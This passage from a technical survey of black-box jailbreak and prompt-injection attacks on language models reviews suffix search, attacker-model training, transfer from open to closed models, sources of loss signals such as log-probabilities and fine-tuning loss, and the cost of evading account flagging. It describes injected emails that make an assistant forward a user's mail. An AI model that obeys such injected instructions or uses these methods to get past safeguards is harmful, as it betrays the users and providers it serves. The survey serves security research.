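queries each. A trained attacker is therefore cheap for someone with thousands of targets and expensive for someone with one. The training queries also don't have to go to the target. For attacks on chatbots, the researchers trained on 16,776 prompts against Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, and contacted the chatbot only for the final attack.

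This saved money, but the attack was much weaker on newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, Llama Guard flagged 7.4% of the answers as unsafe after the trained attack and 2.3% after the untrained one. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 16.0% and 15.6%, so by that measure training made almost no difference.

Training is hardest when the reward is only yes or no. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, studied an algorithm that generates K prompts for each task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all K prompts fail, or all succeed, there are no differences to learn from. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group is useful is

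$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With s = 1/10,000 and groups of ten, only one group in a thousand is useful.

The researchers trained a small language model to write prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Training directly against Luna, or against the more robust Terra, produced no successful attacks, so they trained the attacker on easier targets first. After training on GPT-5-nano, it failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would have an 84% chance of failing all 1,800, so the result doesn't show that its chance was zero. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra, which was enough for training on Terra to begin.

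The final attacker succeeded within ten tries on 45.0% of test cases against Terra and 93.8% against Luna. Success depended heavily on the first target. When training started with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, later training on Luna reached only 1.4%. The attacker had learned to order the model to abandon the user's task, which worked on GPT-4o-mini, but more robust models reject such orders. The ten tries again exclude all the training queries.

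*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) keeps the same target and adds a graded reward. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with the best one so far, and its probability of choosing the new one becomes part of the reward, so two failed suffixes can receive different rewards. On banking tasks, this raised the attack success rate from 25.00% to 36.57% with GPT-5-nano. With GPT-4.1-nano, where most attacks succeeded without it, the gain was only 2.55 percentage points.

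AutoInject trains afresh for each task, using up to 260 queries each time. An earlier method, RL-Hammer, used 3,900 queries to train an attacker that it could reuse. If reuse takes almost no further queries, RL-Hammer averages fewer queries per task than AutoInject's full limit of 260 when the attacker is used over more than 15 tasks.

### Language models that rewrite the whole prompt

An attacker can also avoid most of the training by using a language model that can already phrase requests as people do. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a complete prompt and revises it based on the target's answer, usually for a few rounds. TAP tries several rewrites at once, as branches of a tree, and drops those that change the request.

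These methods need few queries because their proposals are much more likely to work than random tokens. If one rewrite in 50 works instead of one suffix in 10,000, the average number of queries falls from 10,000 to 50, even though each refusal provides just as little information about what to try next. In the *RL-ATTACK* tests on chatbots, PAIR averaged 29 to 57 queries per request.

This approach struggles when the first few ideas fail. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, and it got the model to comply with only two more requests after the third round. The attacking model couldn't identify which refused prompt had come closest to succeeding, and it tended to drift away from the original request to avoid further refusals.

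Adversarial Reasoning combines rewriting with a loss. In each round, the attacking model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, and the algorithm ranks them by loss. A second language model explains why the better prompts might have worked, and a third uses that explanation to revise the instructions. The algorithm keeps up to 32 versions of the instructions, so it can return to an earlier one if the revisions don't help. Against Llama-2-7B, 37% of the method's successes came after the third round.

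The table gives success rates on 50 requests against Llama-3-8B and a version of it trained to resist adversarial prompts. In the last column, the attacking model was the weaker Vicuna-13B instead of Mixtral.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Resistant version | Llama-3-8B, weaker attacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44% | 2% | not applicable |
| PAIR | 66% | 22% | 20% |
| TAP | 76% | 32% | 18% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 88% | 44% | 64% |

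The loss helped most when the attacking model was weak, so a graded signal can partly make up for poor proposals. Using the loss also takes more computation, since each request needed 240 answers from the target and 1,920 loss evaluations. Rewriting isn't always the best choice. Random search inside a handwritten template succeeded on every request with the ordinary Llama-3-8B, but on none with the resistant version.

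When the target returns only text, the loss can come from surrogate models. Sabbaghi and colleagues used the average loss of three open models to guide the rewriting of prompts, then tried all the resulting prompts on the target. This method succeeded on 56% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached 36%, while PAIR reached 20% and TAP 28%. On GPT-4o it reached 86%, which was no improvement on the 88% that TAP achieved without a loss.

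## Do prompts found on open models work on closed ones?

An attacker can download an open model, optimise a prompt on their own hardware, and send the finished prompt to the closed model they want to attack. If the prompt works there too, it has transferred. The attacker can use gradients and hundreds of thousands of loss evaluations on the open model, and send only a few prompts to the closed one. It makes no difference whether the closed model returns probabilities or only text.

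The search takes no measurements on the closed model, so a prompt that lowers the loss on the open model may not lower it on the closed one.

### The first transfer results

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that worked on 25 harmful requests at once. Two runs used the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third added two Guanaco models of the same sizes. The researchers then tried the three suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives the success rates on closed models.

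| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
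| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row makes the attack look most effective because it allows four tries per request. The attack had even more tries against PaLM 2, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

Claude 2 resisted almost every attempt. Zou and colleagues suggest that this has more to do with Vicuna than with Claude's safety training. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and image researchers have long known that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this with similar copies of Claude. They found that suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of closed models. But the explanation predicts that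 these suffixes would do better on Claude in particular, and an average across models doesn't show whether they did.

### Later tests

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each group of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and counted only the increase in harmful answers compared with sending the request alone. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. Suffixes didn't even transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the success on GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

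The three most resistant model families, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, were all trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Transfer also sometimes failed on models outside these families, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, both directly and by transfer.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer, because a suffix that barely works on the model it was optimized on can't be expected to work on others. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama 2 13B, the suffixes raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

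The two studies also measure different things. Zou and colleagues report the best of several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues average over runs to test whether GCG reliably produces a suffix that transfers. Meade and colleagues don't claim that no such suffix exists, and an attacker who can try several suffixes needs only one that transfers.

Other measurements of GCG's transfer vary widely. Kumar and colleagues quote earlier results of 12% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% on GPT-4. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4, both higher than the 9.0% on Llama 2, the model the researchers used to optimise the suffixes. The studies used different model versions, judges and numbers of tries, so the cause of the spread is unclear.

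Kumar and colleagues compensated for unreliable suffixes by trying many on each request. They trained a language model to write suffixes, using examples that had worked on all four Vicuna and Guanaco models. With 200 suffixes for each of 50 requests, their attack succeeded on 96% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% with GPT-4 and 18% with GPT-4o. Adding a few words of agreement after the suffix raised the rate on GPT-4 to 22%.

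### Combining models with different vocabularies

Searching on several models at once should help because a suffix that works on only one may depend on a quirk of that model. Suppose the attacker wants two open models, A and B, to write "Turnips are lovely". The current suffix has a loss of 6.9 on A and 7.4 on B. One swap changes the losses to 5.2 and 7.9, and another changes them to 6.1 and 6.5. A search on A alone would choose the first swap, but a search that adds the two losses would choose the second, because its total is 12.6 instead of 13.1. The second swap lowers the loss on both models, so it is probably the better choice for a third model that the attacker can't see inside.

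GCG also adds up the models' token gradients, which works only if the models share a vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Qwen has 151,643, so their gradients have different lengths. Even a token in both vocabularies may have a different index in each. The two models may also split the same suffix into different numbers of tokens, so the positions may not match either. Zou and colleagues avoided the problem because Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokenizer. Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with the Llama 2 models because their vocabularies differ.

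Loss values are much easier to combine. Each model splits the text in its own way and returns one number, and the attacker adds the numbers. RAILS, the random local search from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, uses the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}_j}\big(\text{Tokenize}_j(x),\,y\big),$$

where the weights w_j favour models on which the suffix doesn't work yet.

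Gradients can still help when the models have different vocabularies. An attacker could use one model's gradients to produce GCG's shortlist, then choose the candidate with the lowest total loss across all the models.

### The RAILS transfer experiment

RAILS optimised suffixes on groups of open models, with 1,024 candidates in each of 600 to 1,000 steps. As in its direct attacks, it selected candidates by testing them on the source models, then tried up to 20 per request on the closed model. The table compares its results with those of GCG and TAP, the latter of which has a language model rewrite the whole prompt. TAP's prompts came from a search on GPT-4 Turbo, so TAP has no transfer result for that model.

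| Target | GCG | TAP | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 60.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | not applicable | 22.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 51.2% |

The RAILS column combines results from two groups of source models, as the full breakdown shows.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
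| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 70.7% | 34.1% | 12.2% |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 78.0% | 34.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 78.0% | 46.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 51.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 41.5% | 22.0% |

The group that scored 82.9% and 51.2% reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, below GCG's 19.5%. The 22.0% comes from a group with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2, and that group did worse on the other two targets. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which group to use but could try suffixes from both.

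Using more source models clearly helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. On GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 alone did slightly better than Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together. The researchers call optimisation across different tokenizers the key to transfer, but the experiment can't separate the tokenizer's effect from the model's. Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer, and replacing Vicuna with Qwen raised success on Gemini from 34.1% to 46.3%. But Qwen was also a better source than Vicuna on its own, so the gain may not have come from the different tokenizer.

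The researchers also compared how different tokenizers split the suffixes. When a suffix came from several models, an average of 84.0% of its tokens under one tokenizer also appeared under another, compared with 81.1% when it came from one model. They take this as evidence that the search finds patterns common to all the models. Most of the gap comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a source in the transfer table nor a closed target. Without it, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%, so this is weak evidence.

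The RAILS figures in both tables are again consistent with a test set of only 41 requests. The three headline results would then be 34 successes on GPT-3.5 Turbo (95% confidence interval roughly 69–91%), 9 on GPT-4 Turbo (12–37%) and 21 on Gemini (37–66%). RAILS's lead over GCG on GPT-4 Turbo is about one request. Most of the GCG and TAP figures don't fit 41 requests, so they probably come from other papers with other test sets, as the baselines for the paper's direct attacks do.

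The number of tries also favours RAILS, since the paper describes GCG as a single-shot method. If RAILS tried all 20 prompts on each request, the average success rate of a single prompt could be as low as a twentieth of the reported figure, or 1.1% on GPT-4 Turbo, 2.6% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reported figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who can make 20 tries, but they don't show that random search finds more transferable suffixes than GCG. A fair test would give GCG the same selection of candidates and the same number of tries.

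In a separate test, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The researchers suggest that long suffixes adapt too closely to the source model. However, when Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes, success rose sharply on GPT-3.5 but fell on GPT-4, which often responded with a request for clarification.

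### Why do some prompts transfer?

One explanation for transfer is that different models represent text in similar ways, so the same prompt exploits the same weakness. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave the answers.

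To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar internal activations in each model. The more the two models' lists overlapped, the more similar the models were considered. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Results varied for less similar models, but some pairs still had strong transfer.

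A correlation like this could have other causes, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model to imitate a second model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of the first model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Attacks optimised on the first model after this training worked better on the second model than attacks optimised on the first model before the training. The second model had supplied no answers to harmful requests, so the first can't have learned from such answers where the second's refusals fail. The result makes the explanation for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 more plausible, although all the models in this experiment were open.

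Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the weakness itself. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. In each model, they located a refusal direction v, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Then they measured how far a suffix pushes a request away from refusal:

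$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v - a_{\text{request + suffix}}\cdot v,$$

where a stands for the activations at the end of the prompt. A suffix with a larger push was much more likely to work on requests for which GCG hadn't optimised it. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one mattered far less.

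Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair. The push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, but too few suffixes worked in the other direction to tell whether it did there too.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the push causes transfer by adding a reward for the push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, successful combinations of request and suffix rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. This supports a causal role for the push, but the success rate was still only 2.1%, and the test didn't include transfer to another model.

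The better transfer from Llama 3.2 fits a wider pattern in which suffixes found on harder-to-attack models transfer better. Among suffixes from three open models in *Snare* (2026), those from Llama 3 8B transferred best. But suffixes are harder to find on such models. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, reports that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% with Mistral.

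A shared origin also helps prompts transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that developers had fine-tuned from the same open model. A predictor based on the open model's activations was about 75% accurate at identifying which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version excluded from its training data. A closed product built on an open model may therefore inherit its weaknesses. But training a model against suffix attacks can prevent this transfer. The defence in *Snare* adds a small set of trained weights to a model, and suffixes almost never transferred between the original and the defended version.

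Transfer can also fail because the search overfits, exploiting details found only in the source model. In the four-model run by Zou and colleagues, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the source models kept dropping slowly. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) divides a fixed budget of 500 steps between several searches instead of one long one, and reports better average transfer to seven other models.

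### How well do suffixes transfer to newer models?

There seems to be no good public measurement of how well optimised suffixes transfer to the leading closed models of late 2026. Papers often report their best results on much older targets. *SALSA* (2026), a suffix generator published in November, reaches a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its only other closed target is GPT-4o. A single suffix that Xu and colleagues optimised on Vicuna 7B worked on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low.

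The best evidence on more recent models comes from prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in emails and other documents that an AI agent reads while it works. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the unwanted action, such as sending an email. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a transfer test with 20 pairs of tasks, injections optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

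Such a small model may be a poor source for attacks on much larger ones. But jailbreaks haven't done much better on GPT-5. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier attack tested on GPT-5 failed on all requests. The paper's own best method succeeded on 18.67% of requests, compared with 46.67% on GPT-4.1.

The published figures for the newest closed models come from image attacks, in which the attacker alters a picture so that the model describes something else. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports transfer rates of 17.7% on GPT-5.4, 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. These rates depend on how closely the description has to match the attacker's goal. They are also weak evidence about suffixes, because images, unlike text, can be changed in tiny steps.

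Transfer may be easier when the model has no reason to refuse. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes suffixes that make a model reason longer than it needs to. Suffixes found on Llama and on Qwen both lengthened the output of OpenAI's reasoning models. On DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen suffixes added 260 tokens and the Llama suffixes added none.

### Transfer, queries or both?

The three approaches need different kinds of access.

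| Approach | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer only | An open model and a few prompts to the target | The search can't correct for differences between the models |
| Queries only | Probabilities or informative answers from the target, often for many queries | Little guidance if every attempt fails |
| Both | An open model and a moderate number of queries | Depends on how well the open model's guesses suit the target |

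Feedback from the target has usually helped when researchers have compared direct attacks with transferred prompts. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, which succeeded in about 5% of attempts, compared with less than 2% for transferred injections. They report that at least one of four attempts worked in 30% of cases. The 5% and 30% figures don't quite agree, since four attempts with an average success rate of 5% can succeed in at most 20% of cases. TAP also produces readable text instead of optimised tokens, so the type of prompt may explain some of its advantage over transfer.

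The exact-string attacks by Hayase and colleagues are a better test of how much feedback helps, because using the target's loss values raised success from zero to 38.8% with the same surrogate. Transfer alone does better on ordinary jailbreaks, because getting some kind of compliant answer is much easier than forcing an exact string.

Attackers can also combine transfer and queries without sending the target any harmful requests during the search. Angell and colleagues collected the target's answers to harmless questions, trained an open model to imitate them, and optimised the attack on the copy. This takes tens of thousands of queries, none of which looks like an attack.

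A cheaper model from the same company can also serve as the surrogate. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers optimised prompts by querying GPT-5-mini and then used them unchanged on GPT-5, where repeating the optimisation would have cost too much. The success rate fell only from 80% to 70% with one memory system, but from 85% to zero with another.

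## Why are black-box attacks a practical threat?

Companies keep the weights of the strongest language models on their own servers and sell access only to the models' outputs. Almost everyone who wants to attack such a model therefore has to use a black-box attack, which relies only on the model's inputs and outputs. The term covers both loss-only and text-only access.

Black-box attacks also take less memory, because they need only forward passes and not backward passes. If the model runs on a company's servers, the attacker needs hardly any hardware. The attacker doesn't need the model's code either, so the same search program can run against any system that accepts text and returns something to score, and it tests the whole system, including its filters and tools.

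### Customers and outsiders

Some attackers are customers who open an account, send prompts and read the answers. Others never deal with the victim's model directly, and instead hide instructions in a web page, an unsolicited email or a code repository. If a user asks an assistant to summarise their latest email, instructions hidden in it could make the assistant send the user's other emails to the attacker. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) call prompt injection the most realistic security problem for systems built on large models.

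An outside attacker can't see how the victim's assistant responds, so they can't measure a loss on it. But most providers let anyone sign up as a developer, so the attacker can test prompts on the same model through their own account. How well this works depends on how accurately they guess the rest of the victim's set-up, such as the assistant's other instructions.

The injected text also has to fit its surroundings. In a computer program, it may have to look like a single-line comment. Labunets and colleagues kept 97% of their injections below 100 tokens, of which the search could change 40. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model didn't give it away. In one test, Gemini gave the attack away by telling the user that a comment in a program for calculating the area of a circle was trying to override the result.

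### Do real attackers run searches?

In 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities published "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection systems as simple blind changes, which require no gradients, knowledge of the model or queries. This is a reason to take gradient-free attacks more seriously, and it may also apply to adversarial prompt search, although blind changes involve no search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who does search, using the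 same strategy as GCG but picking neighbours at random instead of computing gradients.

Handwritten attacks also seem to be the norm for language models. Labunets and colleagues note that people usually write prompt injections against real products by hand and exploit quirks of a particular model. The evidence is limited, though, because much of it concerns intrusion and malware detection, and a provider who receives a finished prompt often can't tell how the attacker found it. Handwritten attacks may also be common only because they still work. If providers fix the easy weaknesses, automated search becomes more attractive.

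Critics can also point out that the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. Someone who wants help with a harmful task can download one and train the refusals away, so they may not need an adversarial prompt. Labunets and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 100 harmful training examples were enough to misalign an OpenAI model. Jailbreaking a closed model therefore mainly gives an attacker abilities that open models don't have yet.

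That argument doesn't apply to prompt injection. An attacker who wants to read someone's email has to attack the assistant with access to it, and can use an open model only for practice.

An attacker who steals a closed model's weights, or waits until the company releases them, can compute gradients, but this is probably the smaller part of what they gain, since the best random search did about as well as GCG with the same amount of computation. The attacker can also read exact probabilities and run as many forward passes as their hardware allows, without a provider watching for suspicious requests.

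### What do providers reveal?

Interfaces usually report log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. An attacker can compute the loss from these. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt around September 2023. Before that, an attacker could include the target string in the prompt and compute its loss.

Attackers could still rebuild the loss from the list of most likely tokens. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its interface so that customers could no longer move a token onto that list by raising its probability. A method based on repeated trials still worked in May 2024, but it took many more queries.

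OpenAI still offers log-probabilities in late 2026, but with restrictions. According to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can get them for the answer's tokens and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to request them only with reasoning turned off, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The company's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them.

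Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users on Google's developer forum have since reported losing them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user quotes an error message that rejects requests for log-probabilities from the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These reports don't cover Gemini 4.

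Anthropic lets customers use its models through OpenAI's software library. Its documentation for this service in 2025 listed the setting for log-probabilities as "ignored".

| Provider | Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off; up to 20 tokens per position |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to users |
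| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, according to a user |
| Anthropic | Claude | None through OpenAI's library (2025) |

Reasoning would make log-probabilities less useful to an attacker even if providers returned them. The model writes a chain of reasoning r between the prompt x and the answer y, so the probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

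Suppose a model's reasoning mentions vegetables 10% of the time, and its answer then starts with "Turnips" with a probability of 0.2. Otherwise, the answer never starts with "Turnips". The overall probability is 0.02, but a single query shows either 0.2 or 0, so the attacker has to send the same prompt many times to estimate the loss.

### Other sources of a score

Attackers can still use other numbers when a provider removes log-probabilities. Several providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The service reports a training loss so customers can see whether the training is working. Labunets and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this number as a noisy substitute for the loss of a prompt. Their search reached success rates of 65% to 82% on Google's Gemini models in a standard test of prompt injection.

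The researchers informed Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual examples. OpenAI had tightened a similar setting around January 2025, before the researchers sent it a report. Labunets and colleagues doubt that such restrictions are a good general solution, because honest developers need the same settings to train their models well. Checking the training data for attacks is also difficult, since an injection needn't contain anything obviously harmful.

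Moderation scores are another source. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let customers request scores from its moderation classifier for both the prompt and the answer. These scores are the classifier's estimate of how harmful a text is, not how likely the model is to write a target string, so they mainly help an attacker get past the moderation filter.

Hayase and colleagues tested this in 2024 on OpenAI's moderation service, which was free at the time. After 2,000 requests, their search had found a single 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the filter. About a third of all the strings in their dataset had passed without a suffix, so the search didn't cause all of these successes, but the service's scores were clearly a good guide for it.

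An attacker can construct a score from the answers even if an interface returns only text, so hiding the probabilities makes the search slower and less reliable but doesn't prevent it.

### How much does a search cost?

RAILS, the random local search from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, shows roughly how many queries an attack can take. On Llama 2, it found the first working suffix after an average of 173 iterations with 1,024 candidates each, or 177,152 loss evaluations. The standard deviation was 145 iterations, so some requests took far more. The average was lower on other models, at 61 iterations on Llama 3 (about 62,000 evaluations), 22 on Qwen (about 23,000) and 12 on Vicuna (about 12,000).

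If each evaluation is one query with 100 input tokens and one output token, the whole search uses about 17.7 million input tokens and 0.18 million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

For comparison, suppose an attack that reads full answers needs 300 queries, a typical number for methods that use a language model to write the prompts. Suppose also that each query has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

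| Model | 177,152 short queries | 300 long queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $1.86 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $37.20 | $2.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $186.01 | $10.50 |

The first attack uses 590 times as many queries but costs only about 18 times as much, because its queries are much shorter. Neither price would deter a determined attacker. The figure for the long search on GPT-6 Astra is hypothetical, since that model doesn't return the log-probabilities that the search needs. The prices also don't mean that a search of this length would succeed on any GPT-6 model, since Llama 2 is a small model from 2023.

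The short queries, with one output token each, also give only the probability of the first word of the answer, while RAILS used the loss on a full target string. The method that Hayase and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 takes pt input tokens and t(t + 1)/2 output tokens to score a target of t tokens after a prompt of p tokens. For p = 100 and t = 10, that is 1,000 input tokens and 55 output tokens per evaluation. If the method still worked, the search would cost about $23 on GPT-6 Luna and $452 on GPT-6 Sol, 12 times the prices in the table.

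### Why do some queries cost more than others?

These prices treat all queries alike, but a query that triggers an alarm can cost an attacker their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied this problem for classifiers that detect forbidden images. They write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

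where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the classifier flags as forbidden.

Debenedetti and colleagues used social media companies' rules to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one. Meta stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 harmless photos to a single album. The researchers concluded that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times worse.

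The existing attacks did not account for this difference, and the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. The attacks measure how far they have to change an image before the classifier stops flagging it, and most do so by binary search. With 1,000 possible distances, binary search finds the right one in about ten queries, but the classifier flags about half of them. An attacker can instead start from a harmless image and move towards the forbidden one in small steps. This takes 500 queries on average, but the classifier flags only the last one.

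Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around this idea and tested one, a modified version of RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The new version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. If the company had followed Meta's rule of seven violations, the attacker would have needed 12 accounts instead of 25. The new version costs less overall if being flagged adds at least about as much to the cost of a query as an ordinary query costs.

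The exchange is often much worse. For HopSkipJump, another attack, the stealthy version reduced the number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised the number of other queries from about 800 to more than a million. By the formula above, the stealthy version is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 ordinary ones. That is within the estimated range but not certain. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) makes a similar objection and proposes attacks that account for both kinds of cost.

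Defenders may notice even a stealthy attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then slow the attacker down, block them or have a person investigate. This judgement about how security teams work has not been measured, but it seems plausible for an attacker who uses only one account.

### Flagged queries in a prompt search

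The trick of approaching from the harmless side isn't easy to apply to jailbreaks. The search starts with a request that the model refuses, and every candidate contains that request, so a provider could flag nearly every query until the search succeeds.

Suppose a provider flags every attack query and closes an account after seven. The 177,152 queries in the RAILS example would then take more than 25,000 accounts, while an attack with 300 queries would take 43. If each account cost $1, an invented price, the accounts for the RAILS search would cost over $25,000, far more than the $1.86 for its tokens at GPT-6 Luna's prices. So the number of queries matters much more than their price, which favours methods that make few, well-chosen queries.

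A provider can't treat every refusal as an attack, since ordinary users also receive refusals. Many accounts belong to companies whose applications serve thousands of people. OpenAI therefore asks developers to send an anonymous identifier for each user, and since June 2026 it has shown them which identifiers are linked to blocked requests. This lets a company remove one attacker without losing its own access.

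Searches for prompt injections are harder to flag because they can use harmless text, such as an instruction to forward an email, and the attacker acts as both the user and the sender. An attacker who searches on an open model avoids being flagged during the search, because the provider sees only the finished prompts.

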